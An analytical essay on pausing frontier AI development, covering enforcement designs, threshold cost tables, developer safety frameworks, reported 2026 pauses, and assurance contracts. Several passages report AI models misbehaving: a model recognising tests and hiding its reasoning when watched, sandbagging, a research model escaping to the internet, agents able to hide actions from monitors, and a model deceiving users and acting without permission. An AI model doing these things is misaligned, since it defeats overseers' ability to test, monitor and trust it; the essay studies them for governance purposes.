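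Courts in many countries would find it hard to force a developer to stop work under a pausing agreement, so the developer could pay the penalty and continue, just as Schelling's house buyer could break his commitment if he stood to lose only $1,000. Alaga and Schuett reply that the contract could set a prohibitive penalty tied to revenue. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, although an auditor who passes messages between them might reduce that risk.

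Alaga and Schuett think that the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. One objection is that auditing pays well, so several firms will offer it, and developers will be tempted to hire the most lenient. An auditor that halts a client's business can also expect to be sued. In a variant with several auditors, all developers must stop if a model fails any auditor's test, but each developer still chooses who audits its own models. A law could assign the auditors and protect them from lawsuits, but that would be close to imposing a legal duty to stop.

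A legal duty offers the best compliance, and it is the only version in which an elected government has a say. But it takes a long time to enact, companies will lobby to weaken it, and a regulator may prefer not to enforce it. Existing consumer-protection powers might fill part of the gap.

Any version of a pause could fail if developers saved up improvements while it lasted and then released them all at once, causing a sudden leap in capability. To prevent this, Alaga and Schuett say the pause must cover capability research as well as release. Because some safety techniques also make models more capable, they suggest limiting the data and computing power for safety work during a pause.

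They were also relaxed about China catching up, partly because they thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models. That argument now looks weak. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. An American pause would therefore slow them too.

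### False alarms and missed detections

A test's mistakes are expensive when it can stop a whole industry. In the five-developer example, a pause costs each company 4, so a false alarm costs 20 in total. Suppose the five companies test 100 models over several years, 10 of them dangerous, and score each model from 0 to 100. All five pause whenever a model reaches an agreed score. The table uses invented error counts to show what happens as that agreed score rises. The cost of a miss is the harm it causes minus the cost of a pause.

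| Score that triggers a pause | False alarms | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if a miss costs 60 | If a miss costs 200 | If a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 0 | 900 | **900** | **900** |
| 40 | 18 | 1 | 420 | 560 | 1,360 |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 300 | 720 | 3,120 |
| 80 | 1 | 6 | 380 | 1,220 | 6,020 |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 60. If it is ten times as bad, the best threshold is 40, and if it is fifty times as bad, 20. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 adds 12 false alarms and catches two more dangerous models, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it from 40 to 20 adds 27 false alarms and catches one more model, so a miss has to be more than 27 times as bad.

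The best threshold also depends on how many developers have to stop. When a miss costs 60, having only the developer of the failed model pause cuts the cost of a false alarm from 20 to 4 and lowers the best threshold from 60 to 40. A scheme could therefore set a low threshold for that developer's pause and a higher one for a pause by all developers. This works only if one developer's pause prevents the harm, and it won't if a rival is about to build the same thing.

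With the threshold at 20, 45 of the 55 pauses would be false alarms. Alaga and Schuett worry that people would then stop heeding the alarms, and participants might well leave the scheme. A second stage of testing can reduce the number of false alarms. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats training compute as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny, since it measures danger only roughly. A cheap test could also serve as a first filter. Suppose that a score of 20 triggers a closer examination, which costs 2 per model and clears 36 of the 45 harmless models but none of the dangerous ones. The 55 examinations would cost 110 and the nine remaining false alarms 180, for a total of 290, which is lower than any total in the table.

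Nobody has error counts like these for real models, and some dangers never produce a score. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. A scheme that responded only to test scores would have missed it, so incidents also need to count as triggers.

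### Models that recognise a test

The example assumes that models do their best on the test. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe.

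For a capability threshold, the particular worry is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the example recognise the test and score below 20. If each miss adds 200 to the total, the lowest achievable total rises from 560 to 1,420. The best threshold also rises, from 40 to 60, because a lower threshold still produces all the extra false alarms but now catches only half as many extra dangerous models.

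Testers need a way to bring out hidden abilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests training the model further on the tasks being tested. Developers also have their own reasons to want a low score, and the paper suggests having automated auditors search a developer's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping test questions private so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

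### Capability tests, safety judgements and standing caps

A capability test can trigger a response, but so can a judgement that safeguards have fallen behind capability. In the second case, the developer presents a safety case, an argument with evidence that its model will not cause harm or escape control, and has to stop if auditors find it unconvincing. A standing cap on the computing power that a developer may use for AI research needs no trigger, because it applies whether or not anyone has found a dangerous model.

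In late 2026, people who all wanted AI to slow down disagreed about this choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would let a government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This combines the first two triggers, since the threshold determines when somebody has to judge the safeguards. He rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Under his rule, developers could keep working until they reached a threshold, and could continue past it if they improved their safeguards to match.

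Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project prefers caps. The group's August proposal would make developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against waiting for a model to fail a safety judgement. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Spies could also steal the methods for building a dangerous model before its developer has released anything. And if bad results stop a developer's work, it has less reason to run the tests that would reveal them.

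Westover also argues that slowing down today gives a company's rivals better evidence that it is serious than promising to stop later, and gives governments more time to negotiate.

The AI Futures Project's earlier August proposal offers Amodei's side some support, because it called limits based on safety cases the ideal if a competent institution ran them. A fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although extra time would be more useful later. A fixed share also cannot address a particular fault, such as a model that tries to pass its own aims to its successor. A safety judgement could force the developer to withdraw that model and correct the fault.

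Westover replies that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* explains part of the difficulty. A researcher might be 80% confident that scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) is not a problem, yet have no way to become much more certain. Auditors would have to make decisions with weak evidence and under commercial pressure, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models. He accepts that they could also hold up development for too long.

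In the running example, the choice between a cap and pauses triggered by tests depends on how good the tests are. A cap costs all five developers something for every model, including the 90 harmless ones. Suppose, generously, that it prevents all the harm. The earlier totals leave out the cost of pausing for the 10 dangerous models, so comparing them with the cap means adding 200 to each total. If a miss costs 200 and no models hide their abilities, the cap beats the best test threshold only when it costs each developer less than about 1.5 per model, compared with 4 for a pause. If half the dangerous models hide their abilities, that limit rises to about 3.2. The case for caps therefore depends on how poor today's tests and safety cases are, and would weaken if they improved. Caps may also use up more of the United States' lead. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to use up part of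 it, though probably not all, while longer delays before release would roughly preserve it because Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

Both sides support a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and Westover suggests six months. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Amodei's version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The waiting period would start whether or not anyone had found the model dangerous, although under Amodei's version someone would still have to decide whether it was significantly more capable than earlier ones.

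### Who may start and end a pause

At the end of 2026, the developer usually decides how to respond to test results. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who tested Astra told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next large training run to January 2027 and will judge for itself whether its safeguards have improved enough to start. Each company would have to pay for its own delay.

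Even an honest company in that position will set the threshold too high. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 1,000, but only 200 of it falls on the five developers. They compare that 200 with the 20 they lose from a false alarm and choose a threshold of 40. The threshold that minimizes total losses, including everyone else's, is 20, and the developers' choice raises the total from 900 to 1,360.

A less honest company can also hide the evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) describes how Boeing concealed the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), asks who would decide whether a developer's risk report is good enough, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement a determined company could not game.

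Rival developers are poor judges for different reasons. Alaga and Schuett expect them to want to resume before the developer whose model failed does. A company that is behind may want a pause so that it can catch up, and the leader may trigger one dishonestly to delay its competitors. If the developers voted, their votes would probably reflect their market positions.

Outside assessors do not lose sales during a pause, but they may depend on the developers for fees or access. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging the estimates of several government-mandated assessors, with each assessor's weight staying the same for every company. Its example limit is a 1% chance per company per month that AI irreversibly takes control from humans. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Averaging would make it harder to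 pressure a single assessor, but it would not help much if none of them could tell a 1% risk from a 3% one.

A government can force a company to stop, but it may give in to lobbying or use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so young, but would still prefer that a government make them rather than the companies.

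Starting and ending a pause call for different qualities. Whoever starts it needs to be close to the model and act quickly, and some mistakes are acceptable if the first stage is short. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts works this way inside the company. Whoever ends the pause has more time and should not profit from restarting, so an auditor or regulator suits the role better than the developer.

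Compensation could also improve the developer's decision. Suppose that, in the example, a common fund repaid four-fifths of the cost of every false alarm. A false alarm would then cost the five developers 4 in total, and a miss would still cost them 200. The ratio would be fifty to one, the same as for society, so they would choose the threshold of 20 themselves. The fund would pay out 720 over the 100 models. Somebody would also have to decide which alarms had been false.

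## Promises made by one developer alone

The simplest way to arrange a pause is for a developer to promise one by itself, without a fund, a contract or a law. Several developers published such promises between 2023 and 2025, in the form of if-then commitments covering their own models. Anthropic withdrew the best known of them in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work anyway.

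### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the company to have each level's safeguards ready before it went further. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By May 2025 the wording was more direct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

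The pledge always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it no longer needed such an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

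Sixteen companies made a similar promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The text makes no exception for when a rival is careless, but each company sets its own thresholds and there is no penalty for ignoring them. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's report on its progress, cites the company's Preparedness Framework, which was first published five months before the Seoul summit.

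Anthropic began to weaken its promises well before it dropped the pledge. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before training an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without publishing those warning-sign tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated. Anthropic had dropped the commitment in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month as the release, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risks in question. Each change may have been sensible, but a standard does little to constrain a company that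 can revise it just before having to meet it.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. One executive explained the rewrite by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

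The old pledge to pause is therefore gone. An appendix contains three narrower promises, all of which depend on competitors:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
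- *All its competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay its own work until it does.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could copy the safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

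The first two promises apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The ability to help an amateur make a chemical weapon doesn't meet either condition. Anthropic plans to keep strong protections on models with that ability, but the appendix contains no promise to delay them.

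The appendix also does not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind and Anthropic is neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be unusual.

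Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace, and can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before it faced the full temptation to break it, the opposite of what Schelling's house buyer does when he makes his bet.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views on the policy's rewrite, an Anthropic employee points out that the company could always revise the policy if rivals did not make similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. One reader commented that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast.

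Some of Anthropic's duties do not depend on what its rivals do. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead mainly because its own contribution is small, the report must say so. In that case, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. None of these duties requires Anthropic to stop. It can also change the policy without advance notice, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

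### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could open new routes, also needs them during development. A developer that lacks the safeguards for a Critical model should therefore stop building it.

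OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It describes some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do.

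| Framework | What the developer promises | What happens if rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | No training or release above a danger threshold without the required safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful | No promise to delay |
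| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An internal body must accept a safety case before general release | Some measures may lapse |

OpenAI's clause limits how far it can lower its standard, but having to be more careful than the least careful developer is still a low standard if that developer is very careless. A developer whose rivals all have such clauses knows that its own lapse could release them from their promises. This may make it more cautious if it fears the danger, or leave it indifferent if it does not.

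OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI had not made a final judgement, but it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. Acting on a suspicion follows Karnofsky's advice to leave a buffer.

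OpenAI then said it needed to go beyond the framework. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use or from staff use to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but outsiders cannot veto them.

### The pauses of 2026

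OpenAI's first pause had two causes, the attack on Hugging Face and the results for Astra. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It announced this suspension on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI moved safety research into the newly secured systems first. The new monitoring system alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

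The second pause began in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to access the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but not for less capable ones. The pause ended on 1 October.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had met that condition. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI described the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A rival that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI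 did would have had trouble finding out when to resume.

During its pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers then released a fixed version, so the pause also benefited people who had borne none of its cost.

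Outside evaluators saw part of OpenAI's defences. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had tested OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October.

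OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra around the end of September. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor, and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This is weaker evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because a company doesn't need a safety pledge to withhold a product its customers would dislike.

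On 30 November, without an incident of its own to respond to, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research. Other research continues. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety work and building systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

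Evaluators working inside Anthropic could in principle confirm that the run has not started, but Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because competitors are so close. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks now would bring about as much improvement on those tasks as twelve weeks did then.

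Judging by events in 2026, a developer's framework is a poor guide to when it will stop. Only OpenAI's August pause was closely connected to a published danger threshold. OpenAI's September pause followed an accident, and Anthropic's delay came nine months after it had dropped its pledge.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long Anthropic's measures would delay future AI systems. According to Lifland, the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly automates AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei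 proposes would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

The pretraining delay has a small effect, probably because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods with the models they already have, and the training run will then start from a better design.

A waiting period also leaves the old model in use, but it applies again to each new model. Suppose a new model would make researchers three times as fast. A 14-day wait would set them back a little over nine days, because they could have done the same work in just under five days with the new model. If the new model would make them only 10% faster, the wait would set them back little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore delay research most when AI does most of the research, which is also when time is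 likely to be most valuable.

These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and the assumptions behind them favour the longer wait. Lifland assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could avoid much of the delay by releasing a series of small upgrades. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes Anthropic will keep it up for years if necessary, but so far Anthropic has committed only to an experiment.

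The figures measure when capabilities arrive, not how safe they are on arrival. Better protection for model weights could be worth six weeks of work even if the next model arrives only three days late. Lifland also sees value in developers practising such waits before they need longer ones. But a delay of a few days gives outsiders almost no time to prepare and governments almost no time to negotiate.

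### What it costs to break a promise

In the five-developer example, breaking a promise to pause had to cost a company more than 2.5. Real developers face several possible penalties.

*Reputation.* Anthropic drew a good deal of criticism when it dropped its pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some stopped giving any weight to promises by AI developers. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. This loss of trust also hurts Anthropic's competitors, because a careful developer's promise carries less weight when people have stopped believing promises in general. Nine months later Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so any concern investors had about the pledge did not keep them away.

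Staff can press a developer to keep its promises, partly because skilled researchers can move to a competitor. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of particular responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies often then take an interest in the same practices. Employees are also well placed to notice a broken promise. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 of them, lets staff report violations anonymously, and promises not to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. This pressure did not preserve the pause pledge, but it probably makes it harder for Anthropic to claim falsely that it has paused.

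*Prospectus statements.* Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to mislead them. A safety promise in a prospectus therefore has more legal force than the same promise on a website. But the law compensates investors for losses, so they have nothing to claim if a company breaks a promise to pause and its share price rises. They would have a loss to claim for if the broken promise led to a disaster and the share price collapsed, but by then it would be too late to pause.

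*Consumer-protection law.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, can act against companies that deceive customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier order on users' privacy. A developer that secretly kept training after saying it had paused would be taking a serious legal risk. It could greatly reduce that risk by openly withdrawing its promise first, because customers would no longer have a false statement to rely on.

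California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to turning a developer's promise into a pre-commitment. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

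Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only California's attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the other duties. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that in its offering. A lawsuit would also bring publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which may matter more to it than the fine. The law does not require advance notice of changes to a framework, so a developer can rewrite its framework, act on the new version and explain the change afterwards.

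### Whether the law encourages weaker promises

SB 53 penalizes developers whose conduct doesn't match what they have published. A developer can bring the two closer by behaving better or by promising less, and its lawyers will probably recommend promising less.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each separated their legal obligations from their broader ambitions. Anthropic says in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian law and the European Union's AI Act. That framework's risk procedures apply to released models and, in some cases, to models in internal use, so OpenAI's promise about Critical models during development is mainly in its *Preparedness Framework*.

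The evidence that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop its pledge is thin. The timing fits, since the law took effect less than two months earlier, and Anthropic now describes the safety goals in its published roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. But Anthropic had been loosening its promises since March 2025, six months before California's governor signed the law, and it attributes the change to competition. It also had less reason to weaken its main policy because its enforceable promises were already in a separate compliance document.

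Splitting the documents lets a company experiment with ambitious safety goals without worrying that each missed deadline will become a lawsuit, while the compliance framework must still describe how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The ambitious policy also remains partly subject to the law, since a lie about how a company manages catastrophic risk could be illegal wherever it appeared. But a legal duty to comply now applies to the document in which the company has least reason to promise a pause. A law that set the minimum content of frameworks would remove much of this problem, though it would then enforce legal requirements rather than the company's own promise.

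### Whether pausing alone helps

The usual objection to pausing alone is that it lets a less careful rival take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on who comes second and how long the pause lasts. If OpenAI and Anthropic are about equally careful, little safety is lost when one overtakes the other, but losing the lead to a developer with weak safeguards would matter a great deal.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to test the objection properly. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks. If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, Anthropic is giving up very little of a lead measured in months, and the public is gaining little time. A long pause would give the public more time but take more of the developer's lead, so the small losses from these short pauses don't show that a developer could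 stop for a year without giving up too much of its lead.

OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Investors may be more tolerant of delays than developers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay, which suggests that a delay of that length need not deter investors. The rise does not show that investors like pauses, because it was a single day's trading in a new and volatile stock, and the announcement came in a long essay that also covered other matters.

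Supporters of unilateral restraint reply that it sets a norm. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice attracts staff and customers, and other companies copy it. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy draws competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safeguards, and that even the best safeguards are still inadequate.

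The events of 2026 modestly support the reply. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its larger models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic kept releasing upgrades to its top models that autumn, and announced its own restrictions two months later. OpenAI's example may have made that decision easier, but public pressure on both companies had also grown, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September.

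There is better evidence for the other half of the reply, that a pause shows that pausing is possible. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training twice, found flaws it had missed while working at full speed, and then resumed. Before 2026 a developer could say that stopping a frontier training programme was impractical, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. That is now much harder to say about a pause of a few weeks. For longer pauses, one laboratory slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would in Gan's model. That is worth having if the danger is large, but the laboratory bears the whole cost of its delay, and Anthropic has already said that it will not promise to slow down alone.

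## Promises that bind only if rivals join

A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still promise to slow down if its rivals do. The most fully worked-out version of this promise is the assurance contract, which binds its signers only once their number reaches a set participation threshold. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work in a similar way, charging backers only if total pledges reach the project's target.

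### Choosing the threshold

In the five-developer example, a pause costs the developer that makes it 4 and gives each of the five 1.5. A developer that pauses alone therefore loses 2.5. An assurance contract removes that risk because it lapses if too few rivals sign. Two signers would lose 1 each, so three is the lowest threshold at which signers gain.

| Signatures required | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all five | Chance that enough sign |
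|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 66% |
| 5 | 3.5 | (none) | 17.5 | 100% |

The payoffs assume that exactly the required number sign. The last column assumes that the developers decide at the same time, without consulting each other, and that all are equally likely to sign. A threshold of three is the hardest to reach here, although it looks the easiest. Each developer signs only about 22% of the time because it hopes that three others will. If they do, it gets 4.5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. With a threshold of five, a developer gains nothing by staying out. It loses nothing by signing if a rival refuses, and gets 3.5 if everyone signs.

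Developers that can talk to each other could agree on which three should sign, but each would rather be one of the two outsiders. The first two to publicly rule out signing would leave the other three to choose between a payoff of 0.5 and nothing. Schelling's house buyer gains the same kind of advantage from his bet.

A threshold of five has a different weakness, because one holdout can block the deal. The other four would each gain 3.5 from its signature, so it could demand up to 14 in return. The developers can limit that demand by agreeing that the contract will take effect with four signatures if the fifth never comes. The four would then get 2 each without the holdout, so its signature would be worth only 6 to them in total. That is still enough to compensate a developer that sees no danger in its models and wants its full cost of 4 back.

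If a pause works only when everyone joins, as in the stag hunt version of the example, the only useful threshold is all five developers. Without a contract, a developer would risk pausing only if each of its rivals was about 85% likely to pause. Developers can sign the contract without that confidence, because nobody pauses until all five have signed.

The contract does not make the signers keep their word in either version. In the original example, a developer that signs and secretly carries on gets 6 instead of 3.5. The contract therefore needs a penalty above 2.5, or a clause that releases the others as soon as they catch somebody cheating.

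### Paying signers if too few join

Even with a threshold of five, developers that expect a rival to refuse may not sign. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). A sponsor promises to pay each signer, say, 0.5 if the contract misses its threshold. A developer that signs then gets 3.5 if all its rivals sign and 0.5 if any of them refuses, while one that stays out gets nothing in either case. Signing is better whatever the others do, which is what game theorists mean by "dominant". If all five developers see this, they all sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

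The bonus helps less when the threshold is lower, because it does not remove the advantage of staying out while others pause. In the example with a threshold of three, a bonus of 0.4 raises the chance of success from 7% to 27%. A bonus above 0.5 would be a mistake, because signers would then earn more if the contract failed than if it succeeded, and could quietly encourage others to stay out.

Laboratory experiments support both the refund and the bonus. In *Voluntary Provision of Threshold Public Goods with Continuous Contributions* (1999), Cadsby and Maynes found that a money-back guarantee helped groups reach their target, especially when the target was high. In *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses* (2017), Cason and Zubrickas found that groups succeeded more often with a bonus. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, found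 that a bonus paid only to early contributors also raised the success rate. An early-signer bonus might suit AI developers, who otherwise have reason to wait and see who else joins. But participants in these experiments paid small sums on the spot, whereas a pause lasts for months and a developer could go back on it at any time. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether developers would sign, but not about whether they would comply afterward.

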